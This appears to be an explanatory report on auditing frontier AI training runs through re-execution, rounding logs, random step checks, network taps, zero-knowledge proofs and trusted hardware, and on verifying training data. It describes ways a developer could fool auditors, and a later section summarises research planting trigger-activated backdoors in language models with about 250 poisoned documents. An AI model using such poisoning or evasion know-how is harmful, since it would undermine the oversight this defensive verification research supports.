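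A trainer who refuses to reveal a hash in time fails the audit. An auditor who makes a false accusation also loses, because the judge's result will match the trainer's. If a client hires several auditors, a single honest auditor is enough to expose any cheating that changed the weights.

The game saves the judge's computing but not the auditor's, since the auditor still has to repeat the entire run.

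### Rounding logs

The game fails if two honest parties get different hashes, which is likely when they use different chips. Srivastava and colleagues have both parties calculate with 64-bit numbers and round the output of each layer to 32 bits. The chips' results usually differ only in the extra digits, which the rounding removes.

Rounding doesn't help when a result falls almost halfway between two 32-bit numbers. For example, if both parties round to whole numbers, the trainer's chip might calculate 2.4999 and round it to 2, while the auditor's calculates 2.5001 and rounds it to 3. To prevent this, the trainer logs "down" for the borderline result, and the auditor copies that choice and also gets 2. For results well away from the halfway point, the trainer logs an instruction to round as usual.

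The researchers tested this on every pairing of three Nvidia chips (the A40, Titan Xp and RTX 2080 Ti), and the final weights matched exactly each time.

| | ResNet-50 (images) | GPT-2 (text) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 23 million | 117 million |
| Task | Training from scratch on 50,000 images | Fine-tuning on 1.1 million tokens of Shakespeare |
| Smallest log for one step | 91 MB | 18 MB |

With the method, the trainer took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. Proof-of-learning would require saving the weights at every step for its most accurate check. For GPT-2, that takes 2.78 GB a step, more than 140 times as much as the method's log.

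Even so, the logs would be enormous for a frontier model. GPT-2 processed 512 tokens per step, so its log took about 35 kilobytes per token. At that rate, a log for the 33 trillion tokens of DeepSeek's V4-Pro would exceed a million terabytes, and a model bigger than GPT-2 would need more per token. Nearly all of the log would be useless, because the auditor in these experiments needed at most about 25 corrections per step, but the trainer couldn't predict which ones.

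A trainer with deterministic software could regenerate the log for selected steps instead of storing all of it. It would still have to do the original training in a more precise number format than the model needs, and frontier developers are moving towards less precise formats to save money. *Verde* also objects that nothing guarantees the differences between chips will stay within the extra digits.

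A dishonest trainer might also tamper with the log. If it knows which chip the auditor uses, it can choose the rounding direction for each borderline result, which lets it pick from a set of slightly different models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the trainer couldn't insert a backdoor of its choice this way, because every model in the set comes from the correct data and settings. They leave a full analysis to future work.

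### Refereed delegation

In refereed delegation, the client gives the same job to two or more trainers and accepts the right answer as long as one of them is honest. *Verde* applies this idea to neural networks and reduces the judge's work to a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication.

In a run of a million steps, each trainer might save 100 evenly spaced checkpoints and send their hashes to a referee. The referee finds the first hash on which the trainers disagree, which narrows the dispute to 10,000 steps. The trainers repeat those steps and save another 100 checkpoints, which narrows it to 100 steps. They then repeat those 100 steps and hash the checkpoint after each one. Each trainer repeats 10,100 steps in total, or about 1% of the run, to find the step where they diverged.

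Each trainer then sends hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step. The referee finds the first operation on which the trainers differ. If they disagree about its inputs, the referee can trace these back to the agreed checkpoint or the data. If they agree about the inputs but not the output, the referee performs the operation itself. This takes about a hundredth of the compute needed to run the model.

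Saving fewer checkpoints reduces storage but increases the computation needed to resolve disputes. With 20 checkpoints instead of 100, the saved weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up a few hundred gigabytes instead of a few terabytes, but the trainers may have to repeat over 5% of the run.

Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* reports that Gensyn, which developed the method, already uses it. The original experiments ran on single GPUs, and the most demanding was fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight model.

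This approach doesn't suit frontier models, because every trainer has to complete the whole run. Training a $100 million model this way would cost at least $200 million, and the second trainer, probably a rival company, would need the developer's data and methods. If the trainers collude, their hashes match and the referee has no disagreement to investigate.

### How many random checks are enough?

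An auditor can check a run by repeating only a random sample of its steps. The auditor repeats each one from its recorded starting point and compares the result with the record. A step is false if the recorded result doesn't follow from the starting point, the committed data and the stated settings.

If a fraction *f* of the steps is false, a single random check misses with probability 1 − *f*. The chance that *k* checks catch at least one false step is therefore

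1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

Suppose a developer falsified 100 steps out of a million by adding documents it had left out of the committed dataset. Then *f* is 0.0001, and an auditor who makes 1,000 checks has a 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 9.5%, chance of catching the developer. For a 95% chance, the auditor needs about 30,000 checks, or 3% of the run.

The table extends this to other numbers of false steps, assuming that each step costs $100, as in a $100 million run, and that the auditor never checks the same step twice.

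| False steps in a million | Checks for a 95% chance of catching one | Share of the run | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 | 0.03% | $30,000 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.3% | $300,000 |
| 100 | 30,000 | 3% | $3 million |
| 10 | 259,000 | 26% | $26 million |
| 1 | 950,000 | 95% | $95 million |

Random checks can therefore catch widespread cheating with few samples, but they need very many to catch a little. Cankaya points out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that if 3,000 randomly chosen records all pass, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the records are false, however many records there are. That is useful if the records are customers' requests and the auditor wants to rule out large-scale misuse. But 0.1% of a million training steps is 1,000 steps, and a developer could plant a backdoor with far fewer.

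An auditor who checks individual steps can detect a false step only by checking that step itself. Suppose the developer trained on hidden documents in step 500 and the auditor checks step 501. The auditor loads the recorded weights from the end of step 500, which already contain the effect of the hidden documents, and trains on the declared data for step 501. The result matches the record exactly, because step 501 used only the declared data. The later steps did too, so they would also pass, even though the hidden documents influenced all of them. Repeating the run from the beginning would reveal the change, because even a tiny difference early in training can lead to very different weights.

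A developer could exploit this by joining the record of a clean run to the weights of a different model through a single false step. Random checks would almost certainly miss that step. Jia and colleagues' rule is useful here because the false step would usually change the weights far more than a genuine one. An auditor could check the steps with the largest changes as well as a random selection, and always confirm that the last recorded weights are those of the released model.

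The developer must not learn which steps the auditor will check until it can no longer alter the record. In a design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the developer links the hashes from each step into a chain, and the auditor signs the end of the chain before anyone reveals the random seed that selects the steps.

Even a modest chance of detection may deter a developer. Cankaya argues that cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of getting caught times the penalty exceeds the expected gain. With 1,000 checks and 100 false steps, the penalty would have to be more than ten times the gain. Such a penalty is plausible for a company that could lose its licence to operate, but less so for a state that believes it is about to gain a decisive military advantage.

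Deterrence also depends on distinguishing cheating from accidents. At the rate of silent data corruption that Google expected for its first Gemini models, a three-month run might contain about ten corrupted steps. An auditor who made 30,000 random checks would have about a one-in-four chance of finding at least one of them, even if the developer was honest. Cankaya warns that cheaters will have an excuse if the parties can dismiss such mismatches as malfunctions, but that the agreement will collapse if they treat every mismatch as a violation. The parties need to measure the usual error rate in advance and agree on how to investigate mismatches.

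### Storage

The price of $3 million for 30,000 checks assumes that the auditor can start from any step, which requires saving the complete training state at every step. For a model with 405 billion weights in 16-bit numbers, the weights alone take up about 810 GB. Exact replay also needs the optimizer's state. The common Adam optimizer stores two running averages for every weight, which add about 3.2 TB if kept as 32-bit numbers. A full checkpoint is therefore about 4 TB, and a million of them would need about 4 million TB.

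Saving fewer checkpoints makes the checks take more computation. If the developer saves one every 1,000 steps, then to check step 123,456 the auditor has to load the checkpoint from step 123,000 and repeat every step in between. With 30,000 random checks, an average of 30 fall between consecutive checkpoints, so the auditor has to repeat almost the whole run.

| Full checkpoint every | Storage | Share of the run to repeat for 30,000 random checks | Computing cost |
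|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 4,050,000 TB | 3% | $3 million |
| 10 steps | 405,000 TB | 15% | $15 million |
| 100 steps | 40,500 TB | 69% | $69 million |
| 1,000 steps | 4,050 TB | 97% | $97 million |

The auditor could instead check 300 whole segments of 100 steps each, which is also 3% of the run. This works about as well if the 100 false steps fall in different segments. But a developer who knew the plan could put them all in one segment, and the auditor would have only a 3% chance of choosing it.

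A better solution is to audit the run while it happens. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that the developer keep the weights from only the most recent steps. Storing the weights from the last 100 steps of a 405-billion-weight model takes 81 TB, which they consider modest for a frontier cluster. Including the optimizer's state would raise the total to about 405 TB. The auditor would challenge random steps within that window, and the developer could then delete the stored data.

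The developer would still have to write a full checkpoint at every step. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* explains that saving more often reduces the work lost to each failure but takes more time away from training. In its example, a 5-second save every 10 minutes takes less than 1% of the time. If a training step took 10 seconds, the same save after every step would make training take 50% longer, unless the chips could keep working during the save.

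Hashing every step also slows training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose hashing selected intermediate results on the GPUs during training. They measured a slowdown of 1.6% to 3.3% with their current software and hope to reduce it to between 0.5% and 1.5%.

Live auditing requires the developer to give the auditor access before training starts. If someone discovers a problem with the model a year after its release, the auditor can check steps they didn't check during training only if the developer kept enough checkpoints to replay them.

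### Do the records describe the real run?

So far, all the evidence has come from the developer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that without an independent witness, a developer could invent consistent records of computations that never took place. This wouldn't matter to an auditor who repeated every step, because a complete and correct record that ends in the released weights shows how to produce them, wherever the computation happened. But an auditor who checks 3% of the steps can't be sure about the rest. Auditors also can't learn from the records about any training that the developer chose not to record.

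One proposed witness to the run is a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable. Servers exchange huge amounts of data during training, and the tap hashes it. If the software is deterministic, the same step always produces the same traffic. When the auditor challenges a step, the developer can regenerate its traffic, and the auditor can compare the hash with the one from the tap. To pass this check, an invented record would have to match the data that crossed the cables.

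Ideally, the auditor would own the taps. As a quicker alternative, programmable network cards in the developer's servers could do the hashing and attest to the software they run, but a well-resourced developer might compromise them. Neither the taps nor the cards capture traffic between chips in the same server. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek's V4, and the team still has to work out exactly how the numbers in a calculation correspond to packets on the network.

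Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combines taps with isolated sites for repeating the computation. The working paper assumes the hardest case, in which the developer and the verifier are rival states that don't trust each other's chips:

1. A tap with fixed, non-programmable circuits hashes all traffic in and out of a group of servers.
2. The tap sends the verifier only the hashes. A splitter in the optical fibre gives the developer an identical copy, so that it can recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap isn't leaking secrets.
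3. The developer keeps the underlying data or makes sure that it can reproduce them.
4. The verifier later selects some hashes at random. The developer enters the matching data into a guarded site inside its own data centre, with no uncontrolled connection to the outside.
5. Three small clusters at the site repeat the computation. The developer trusts one of them, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Results leave the site only if all three agree, and if nothing is wrong, they may consist of just the hashes that passed.

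The clusters need fast AI chips, which are too complicated for anyone to inspect fully. Cankaya proposes controlling each chip with a much simpler computer. The simple computer gives the chip the inputs but not the developer's claimed result, then compares the chip's output with that result. A compromised chip can't just return the claimed result, because it never receives that result.

If the developer can't produce data that match a hash, it fails the check outright. If the data match but the repeated computation gives a different result, the parties have to investigate, because the cause might be a false record or a technical fault. To keep such faults rare, the developer must record everything that affects rounding, such as chip type and batch sizes.

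Training is harder to monitor this way than ordinary use of a model. A group of a few hundred chips can answer customers' requests on its own, and the traffic in and out is mostly text and files. A training run, however, may occupy an entire cluster. The verifier must either put taps around the whole cluster or tap the links that carry gradients between servers. Those links are so fast that the verifier could probably examine only random samples of the traffic. Engineers don't yet know whether they can reliably split the light in such fast links without disrupting them.

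*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from the hardware firm Amodo, describes a pilot that combines network taps with repeated computation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot's checking method, DiFR, is for finished models and tolerates some numerical differences, so the pilot won't show whether taps can support exact checks of training.

Taps also can't detect a cluster that they aren't connected to. A developer could run a fully monitored training run in one data centre and train a different model in a secret one. Cankaya proposes guarding the monitored site and looking for hidden transmissions from its servers, but this wouldn't uncover a second site. Amodo expects verification to rely partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, who might uncover it.

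## Can cryptographic proofs or trusted hardware take the place of re-running?

An auditor who repeats a training step needs the developer's data, code and checkpoints, or a guarded site that holds them. Two other methods could keep these secret. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer gives the auditor cryptographic evidence that it carried out a computation correctly. With trusted hardware, the chip that trained the model signs a statement of the computations it ran.

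### What a zero-knowledge proof of training would show

Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) describe the usual goal as having the developer prove that it started from a committed dataset and a random seed, applied the correct algorithm at every step, and produced a particular model. The auditor should learn nothing else about the data or the weights. If the proof covers the whole run and the released weights, it rules out undeclared data and undeclared training steps.

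Checking a result can take much less work than calculating it. Suppose a developer claims that multiplying matrix A by matrix B gives matrix C:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 50]

The checker picks random numbers, say *r* = (1, 2), and compares two calculations:

- B times *r* is (17, 23), and A times that is (63, 143).
- C times *r* is also (63, 143), so C passes.

If the developer had written 51 instead of 50, the second calculation would give (63, 145) and expose the error. Multiplying two matrices with 16,384 rows and columns each takes about 4.4 trillion small multiplications, while this check takes about 800 million. Proof systems apply a related test, called sumcheck, to numbers that stay hidden behind commitments. For functions such as exponentials, proof systems use a public table of correct inputs and outputs, and the developer proves that every input-output pair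 it used is in the table.

These tests need exact arithmetic. GPUs round during training, and the two calculations above add numbers in different orders, so their results could differ even if C were the chip's correct output. Earlier systems avoid this by converting the model to fixed-point numbers. With a scale of 1,000, for example, 0.3712 becomes the whole number 371, and sums of whole numbers don't depend on the order of addition.

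The proof then covers an approximation of training that rounds differently from the real run and so produces different weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* therefore guarantees correct training only within tolerances for these approximations. A developer could train in fixed-point numbers from the start and release the resulting model, but frontier developers don't train this way.

### How large a model can these systems handle?

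*zkDL* (Sun and Zhang, 2023) proved single training updates of a small network. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kaizen, which can prove a series of updates. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presented a system, later renamed VeriLoRA, for much larger models.

| System | Date | Computation proved | Time to make the proof |
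|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | July 2023 | One update of an 8-layer network with 10 million weights, on 64 examples | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen | February 2024 | One update of an image network with 10 million weights, on 16 examples | 22 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | August 2025 | One update in fine-tuning models with 3 to 13 billion weights, on 1 example | 2 to 4 minutes, plus 3 to 9 minutes for commitments |

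The times aren't directly comparable because the networks differ and Kaizen does more. It folds each new proof into the previous one, so a single 1.36-megabyte file covers all the training so far, and anyone can check it in about a tenth of a second. But the developer still has to prove every update. At 22 minutes each, proving 10,000 updates would take about five months. In the version of the paper published later that year, each update takes about 15 minutes, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

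VeriLoRA can handle larger models because it generates proofs for LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones fixed. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, tested it on a model with 7 billion weights. Proving an update took 5,000 to 11,100 times as long as the update itself, depending on text length. If that ratio held for pretraining, proving every step of a $100 million run would cost at least $500 billion.

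Generating these proofs is slow partly because AI chips are designed for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems calculate with numbers about 256 bits long. The proof also has to account for every intermediate result. For one update of a 7-billion-weight model, VeriLoRA allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, which fits on one GPU only because it works through the layers one at a time.

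*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a much higher, often-cited estimate of about 500,000-fold overhead. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite this as an overhead for training, but Baker and colleagues derived it from proofs about running a finished model. They compared a model that normally generates 668 tokens per second with a system that took 803 seconds per proof, and assumed each proof covered one token. Xia and colleagues report that the 803-second proof covered 2,048 tokens, so the estimate is probably far too high even for running a model. When they tested the same system, proving one layer took 249 to 341 times as long as running it.

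Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove training by having the developer prove how well the finished model scores on a set of texts. The developer commits to the model before the auditor picks the texts. The researchers estimate that proving the main operations of a 13-billion-weight model would take 131 seconds, based on separate tests of each operation. The proving time doesn't depend on how long training took. Such a proof could support a claim about a model's behaviour, but it wouldn't show how the developer trained the model.

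### A design for proving a frontier run

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argued in June 2026 that a developer could prove the arithmetic its GPUs actually do, at an affordable price, by proving only random samples of it. Nobody has built the system yet. It would work as follows:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the training specification, the dataset and the starting weights. The specification lists every operation in a training step, including the order in which the chips add numbers. The developer keeps it private.
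2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. The developer runs one training step on them from the starting weights and proves that it followed the specification. It couldn't have prepared the result in advance, because the auditor picks the examples after the commitment.
3. During training, the developer hashes six intermediate results per layer at every step and publishes the hashes.
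4. The auditor picks random steps, and random numbers within those steps. The developer repeats the steps on ordinary GPUs, then proves that the chosen numbers match the published hashes and follow from their inputs.

Suppose the auditor picks one number from the output of a matrix multiplication. A public checking program takes the row and column that should produce this number and confirms that they match the hashes. It multiplies and adds them in the specified order, rounding as the GPU does, and compares the result with the recorded number. The developer runs this program and sends the auditor a proof that the check passed, without revealing the row, the column or the specification.

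The program checks numbers one at a time because the shortcut with random *r* doesn't work on rounded arithmetic. With 4,605 random checks, a developer who falsified 1% of the numbers in a result would have about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of escaping detection. If the developer falsified only 0.01% of them, the same checks would catch it 37% of the time, and only if the auditor had picked the right step.

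The proofs can also enforce a limit that the developer announces before training. For example, each proof can include a running total of the computing used. If the total exceeds the limit, the developer can't produce a valid proof.

### Why the design still needs determinism

This kind of proof still requires the developer to re-run training, but it lets the auditor check the re-run without seeing the secrets. When the auditor challenges a step, the developer has to recreate intermediate results that it hashed during training but didn't keep. If one number differs in its last bit, the hash won't match and an honest developer will fail the check. The run therefore has to be bitwise reproducible, at least on the developer's own cluster.

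Saving every intermediate result would avoid the second run, but the order of addition would still have to be fixed, because the checking program has to add the numbers in the same order as the GPU to get the same rounding.

### What would it cost, and when could it be ready?

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would slow the training of a 405-billion-weight model by 2% to 10%, mostly because of the overhead of making training deterministic, which they measured on eight chips.

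The researchers estimate that proving a full training step, even by sampling, would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost $14,000. In their example of a $100 million run with 100,000 steps, an ordinary step costs about $1,000. Proving a step would therefore cost about 14 times as much as repeating it, so the advantage of proofs over re-execution is secrecy.

One proposed mix of checks would cost about $326,000. Most of the checks would each cover a single operation, and only ten would cover a full step. If a developer had falsified 1% of the steps, those ten would have less than a 10% chance of including a falsified step. For a 95% chance, the auditor would need about 300 full-step proofs, which would cost about $4.2 million.

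The researchers estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, or until mid-2029, if work on their 13 open problems goes well. They warn that their assumed proving speed may be optimistic.

The design also leaves out much of how developers now build frontier models:

- *Mixture-of-experts models.* The developer would also have to commit to which experts processed each token, and prove that the router chose them correctly.
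- *Reinforcement learning.* The model's own outputs become its training data, so the developer would have to prove that the model really produced them. If another model scores the outputs, that model needs its own training record.
- *Training across several data centres.* Different organisations may control the links between sites, which complicates the network taps that the design relies on.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect to add these later without redesigning the system.

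### Has anyone proved backpropagation at this scale?

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call proving backpropagation (the backward pass) the riskiest part of their plan, and say a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol. They write that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a model with at least a million parameters.

That claim is wrong as worded. zkDL in 2023 and Kaizen in 2024 each proved complete training updates, including backpropagation, for a network with 10 million parameters. The paper mentions zkDL elsewhere as a system for models with tens of millions of parameters.

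The paper's list of open problems includes a narrower version of the claim, which is that nobody has proved backpropagation for a full language model in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use. These results are consistent with that version. Kaizen's network processed images, and systems of its type use fixed-point numbers. Kaizen therefore shows that proving backpropagation is possible at this size, but not that a proof can reproduce a GPU's rounding with a reasonable amount of computation.

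### How trusted hardware records a run

A trusted execution environment can certify training much as the AICert prototype does. It hashes each piece of software before running it, then hashes the starting checkpoint, the data and the resulting weights, and signs a report of all these hashes with a private key that the developer can't read. Unlike AICert, it keeps the data secret, even from the computer's owner.

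The verifier checks the signature and confirms that the software's hash belongs to a program it has examined. For a long run, it also checks that each report's starting weights match the final weights in the previous report.

The main advantage over re-execution is that the run doesn't have to be repeatable. The signature ties the inputs to the weights that run produced, whatever order the chips added the numbers in. If the developer trains again and gets different weights, the second run gets its own valid report. A developer could therefore use fast nondeterministic kernels, mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning without having to reproduce the run.

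The verifier still can't tell from the report whether the chip did the arithmetic correctly. A chip with silent data corruption would sign wrong results just as it would correct ones. If training wasn't deterministic, re-running it wouldn't show whether the arithmetic was correct either.

A developer might also hide an embarrassing run by deleting its report. Baker and colleagues suggest that system software the developer can't turn off could make every chip report all its work. But the software would also have to recognise weights and data the developer had disguised, and they list this as an unsolved problem.

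### Speed and security on current chips

Nvidia, Huawei, Google and Graphcore have built or announced trusted hardware for AI chips. The UK's AI Security Institute has used some of this technology to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Training a frontier model is a much larger job that would require protecting thousands of chips, the ordinary processors that control them and the links between them.

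Xia and colleagues describe trusted hardware as fast, but give no figure for a whole training run inside it. Their closest measurement is from a system that fine-tunes on ordinary chips, commits to intermediate results and later repeats a sample of the work in trusted hardware. The system slowed training by 11% to 36%. For a model with 14 billion weights, it had to store 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. These figures are of little use for estimating the slowdown or storage needs of training entirely inside protected hardware on a large cluster.

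The verifier also has to trust the manufacturer, which usually decides what software to approve and vouches that a signing key belongs to a genuine chip. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could approve the software instead, but it would still have to trust the chip's design and production. China would find that hard to accept if the chips came from an American company, as would the United States if they came from Huawei.

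Even an honest manufacturer can make insecure chips. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who in 2020 used a laptop to break Intel's version of the security chip behind AICert, although the chip had a high security certification. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and secure start-up. Researchers found further physical weaknesses in trusted hardware in 2025 and 2026. These matter because the developer under inspection usually has physical access to the chips.

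A software update can fix some flaws, but others are permanent. Baker and colleagues warn that making existing clusters trustworthy could require replacing millions of chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that designing and deploying special chips for verification would take six to ten years.

### Comparing the three methods

| | Re-execution | Zero-knowledge proofs | Trusted hardware |
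|---|---|---|---|
| Whom or what the verifier must trust | The computer that repeats the work; everyone else must trust the auditor | The cryptography and the checking program, plus network taps in the 2026 design | The manufacturer, the chip's design and its physical security |
| What stays secret | Little from the auditor, unless the work takes place at a guarded site | Data and weights; the 2026 design also hides most of the model's architecture | Data and weights, as long as nobody breaks the protection |
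| Overhead | Usually a few percent for determinism on the same type of chip, plus the cost of the repeated steps | 5,000 to 11,100 times for a fine-tuning update; an estimated 2% to 10% in the 2026 design, plus the proofs | Unclear for a full run; 11% to 36% for fine-tuning with sampled checks |
| Largest demonstration | Outsiders can replay single steps of a 1.6-billion-weight model; Meituan re-ran steps internally on a much larger one | One LoRA update of a 13-billion-weight model, or full training updates with 10 million weights | Sampled checks of fine-tuning on a 14-billion-weight model |

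Re-execution seems the best choice at present for a regulator that can inspect a developer's data in confidence. It takes less computation than the proposed proofs and doesn't depend on a chip's key staying secret. Proofs would be most useful between rivals who can't agree on an auditor, but no one can yet produce them for a frontier run.

Trusted hardware could sign a record of every step of a run, including steps that an auditor has no time to repeat. An auditor could also re-run a random sample of the signed steps, so that a developer who forged records with a stolen signing key would still risk getting caught. But those steps would have to be repeatable, so the developer would still need deterministic training.

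## Can a developer show what data a model was and was not trained on?

A developer can show that it used a dataset by committing to the data and letting a verifier check a few training steps. Showing that it didn't use something is much harder, because that requires a complete record of training and a search of all the data. Many safety claims require this harder proof, such as claims that the training data contained no leaked test questions, private records or poisoned documents.

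### One claim of each kind

Suppose a developer says it trained on a licensed archive of 50,000 medical papers. Before training, it published the Merkle root of its dataset, with the documents in training order. The verifier picks 60 papers at random. For each one, the developer proves the paper's position in the committed dataset, which determines the training step that used it. The verifier re-runs those 60 steps and gets the recorded weights every time. If the developer had skipped 5% of the archive, all 60 checks would pass only 4.6% of the time (0.95^60). At $100 per step, re-running the steps costs $6,000.

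The steps have to be bitwise reproducible, or the effect of a missing paper could be mistaken for rounding noise. The verifier also has to confirm that the steps belong to the run that produced the released model and not to an abandoned one.

Suppose the developer says it did not train the model on any questions from a 1,000-question safety test. The verifier needs evidence about every training step from the random starting weights to the released ones, since a single unchecked step could contain all 1,000 questions. The verifier also has to search the whole dataset for those questions.

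A developer can search training data for a particular text, but the search can miss some overlaps. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, needed documents that the open model OLMo 2 had not been trained on. They searched 8.3 tebibytes of its published training data for passages of at least 40 words that matched their candidate documents, and discarded 156 documents they had expected to be new. They warn that shorter or heavily paraphrased overlaps may remain. Many test questions are shorter than 40 words, so the same search would miss them even if the training data contained exact copies.

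*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) offers a less demanding way to answer both kinds of question. A program on the developer's machines writes a signed record of every training step. Each entry contains a short fingerprint of the weights before and after the step, and a hash of every fixed-length run of consecutive tokens. The "after" fingerprint of one step has to match the "before" fingerprint of the next, which makes it hard to slip in an undeclared step. The program also replays a random 1% of steps, and the developer learns which ones only after committing to the results. A verifier can look up a test question by its hashes without holding the dataset.

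This made training take up to 19% longer for a model with 2 billion weights on two GPUs. The practical version relies on the developer being unable to alter the recording program, which is disguised to resist tampering but runs on the developer's own computers. The lookup also finds only exact matches, so it would miss a reworded question.

### What models briefly remember

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes an early protocol for checking a developer's account of its training data. The protocol relies on a language model doing slightly better on text it has just trained on, an advantage that fades as training continues.

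1. The developer hashes its dataset and combines the result with a random number to get the seed, which sets the starting weights and the data order. Changing one bit of one document gives a completely different order. This keeps a developer from writing documents that steer training towards a model it already has, because it can't know what the weights will be when each document comes up.
2. After training, the developer gives the verifier the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
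3. The verifier samples 1% of the texts from each segment of training. For each text, it subtracts the model's error on that text from its average error on texts held out of training. If the errors are 3.05 and 3.20, for example, the score is 0.15. The average score for a segment should peak at the checkpoint immediately after it.
4. The verifier looks for segments in which the weights changed unusually much and re-runs them, allowing for rounding differences.

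The new tests need about 1.3% as much computing as the training run, not counting any re-runs. In experiments on a model with 124 million weights, they detected a record that joined two different runs and another that contained invented checkpoints. They could also estimate how much of the declared data the developer had skipped.

The memory test can't detect secret additions, because the verifier can only test documents it knows about. When the researchers added 50% more data to one segment, the test didn't detect it. However, the weights changed by a suspiciously large amount, and re-running the segment confirmed the addition. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would go undetected, so the protocol can't rule out backdoors or copyright violations. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data don't exist until the model produces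 them.

Later work by Liu and Sharma supports this assessment. They found that the memory test rarely detected added data, while their replays detected it at about the rate they had predicted. The protocol therefore provides useful evidence that a model was trained on particular data, but weak evidence that it was not trained on other data.

A developer could also forge the data. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how a developer accused of training on a document could argue that it might have obtained the same model without it. The developer would replace the batch containing the document with one that changes the weights in nearly the same way. But *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that existing forgeries don't match the original closely enough to fool a verifier. Deterministic training makes forgery even harder, because the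 replacement has to produce the same weights bit for bit.

### Testing a dataset without seeing it

A developer may be willing to commit to its dataset but not to show it. For this case, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest testing random samples. The verifier picks positions in the committed dataset, and the developer runs a public classifier on the text at those positions, such as one that detects instructions for making weapons. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that the texts came from the committed dataset and how many the classifier flagged, without revealing the texts.

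The Hoeffding bound then limits the share of the whole dataset that the classifier would flag. If the verifier tests *n* random texts, the true share exceeds the share in the sample by *ε* or more with a probability of at most

e^(−2*nε*²)

For 95% confidence and a margin of one percentage point, the verifier has to sample about 15,000 texts. If the classifier flags 0.5% of those texts, the verifier can be 95% confident that the classifier would flag less than 1.5% of the dataset. A margin of 0.1 points requires 1.5 million texts, and 0.01 points requires 150 million.

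The bound is looser than necessary when the sample contains no flagged texts. In that case, the formula for random step checks gives a tighter bound, and 15,000 clean texts show that the share is below about 0.02%. This still doesn't show that the share is zero. In a dataset of a billion documents, 1% is 10 million documents and 0.02% is 200,000.

These figures also depend on the classifier. If it misses half of all forbidden texts, the true share could be twice the limit. A dishonest developer could test its documents on the public classifier beforehand and keep the ones that pass. *ZKPROV* (2025) needs no classifier because an authority, such as a health-care institution, certifies the dataset, but then everyone has to trust the authority's judgement.

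### How much harm can a few documents do?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed in documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Creating this backdoor took about the same number of documents in every size of model, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The attack worked with 250 documents but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

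If a billion-document dataset contained 250 poisoned documents, a random sample of 15,000 would have less than a 0.4% chance of including any of them. The verifier would need to sample about 12 million documents for a 95% chance, and the classifier would still have to detect the poison.

Replaying 1% of training steps works better if the developer left the poisoned documents out of its declared data. If each document was in a different step, the replays would have a 92% chance of catching at least one. If the developer put ten in each of 25 steps, the chance would fall to 22%. Putting them all in one step might weaken the backdoor, because Souly and colleagues found that attacks needed more documents when poison made up a large part of each batch. Replays don't help if the poison is in the declared dataset, which could easily happen to an honest developer that collects text from the web.

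Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and 13 billion weights is small by frontier standards. But the same pattern appeared when the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Until someone shows that larger models need much more poisoned data, a verifier shouldn't assume that a very small share of it is harmless.

### When another model wrote the data

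Developers increasingly train on text that other models wrote. This text can affect a model in ways that nobody could predict from reading it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025. Cloud's team told a "teacher" model that it loved cats, had it continue lists of numbers, and removed everything except the numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal.

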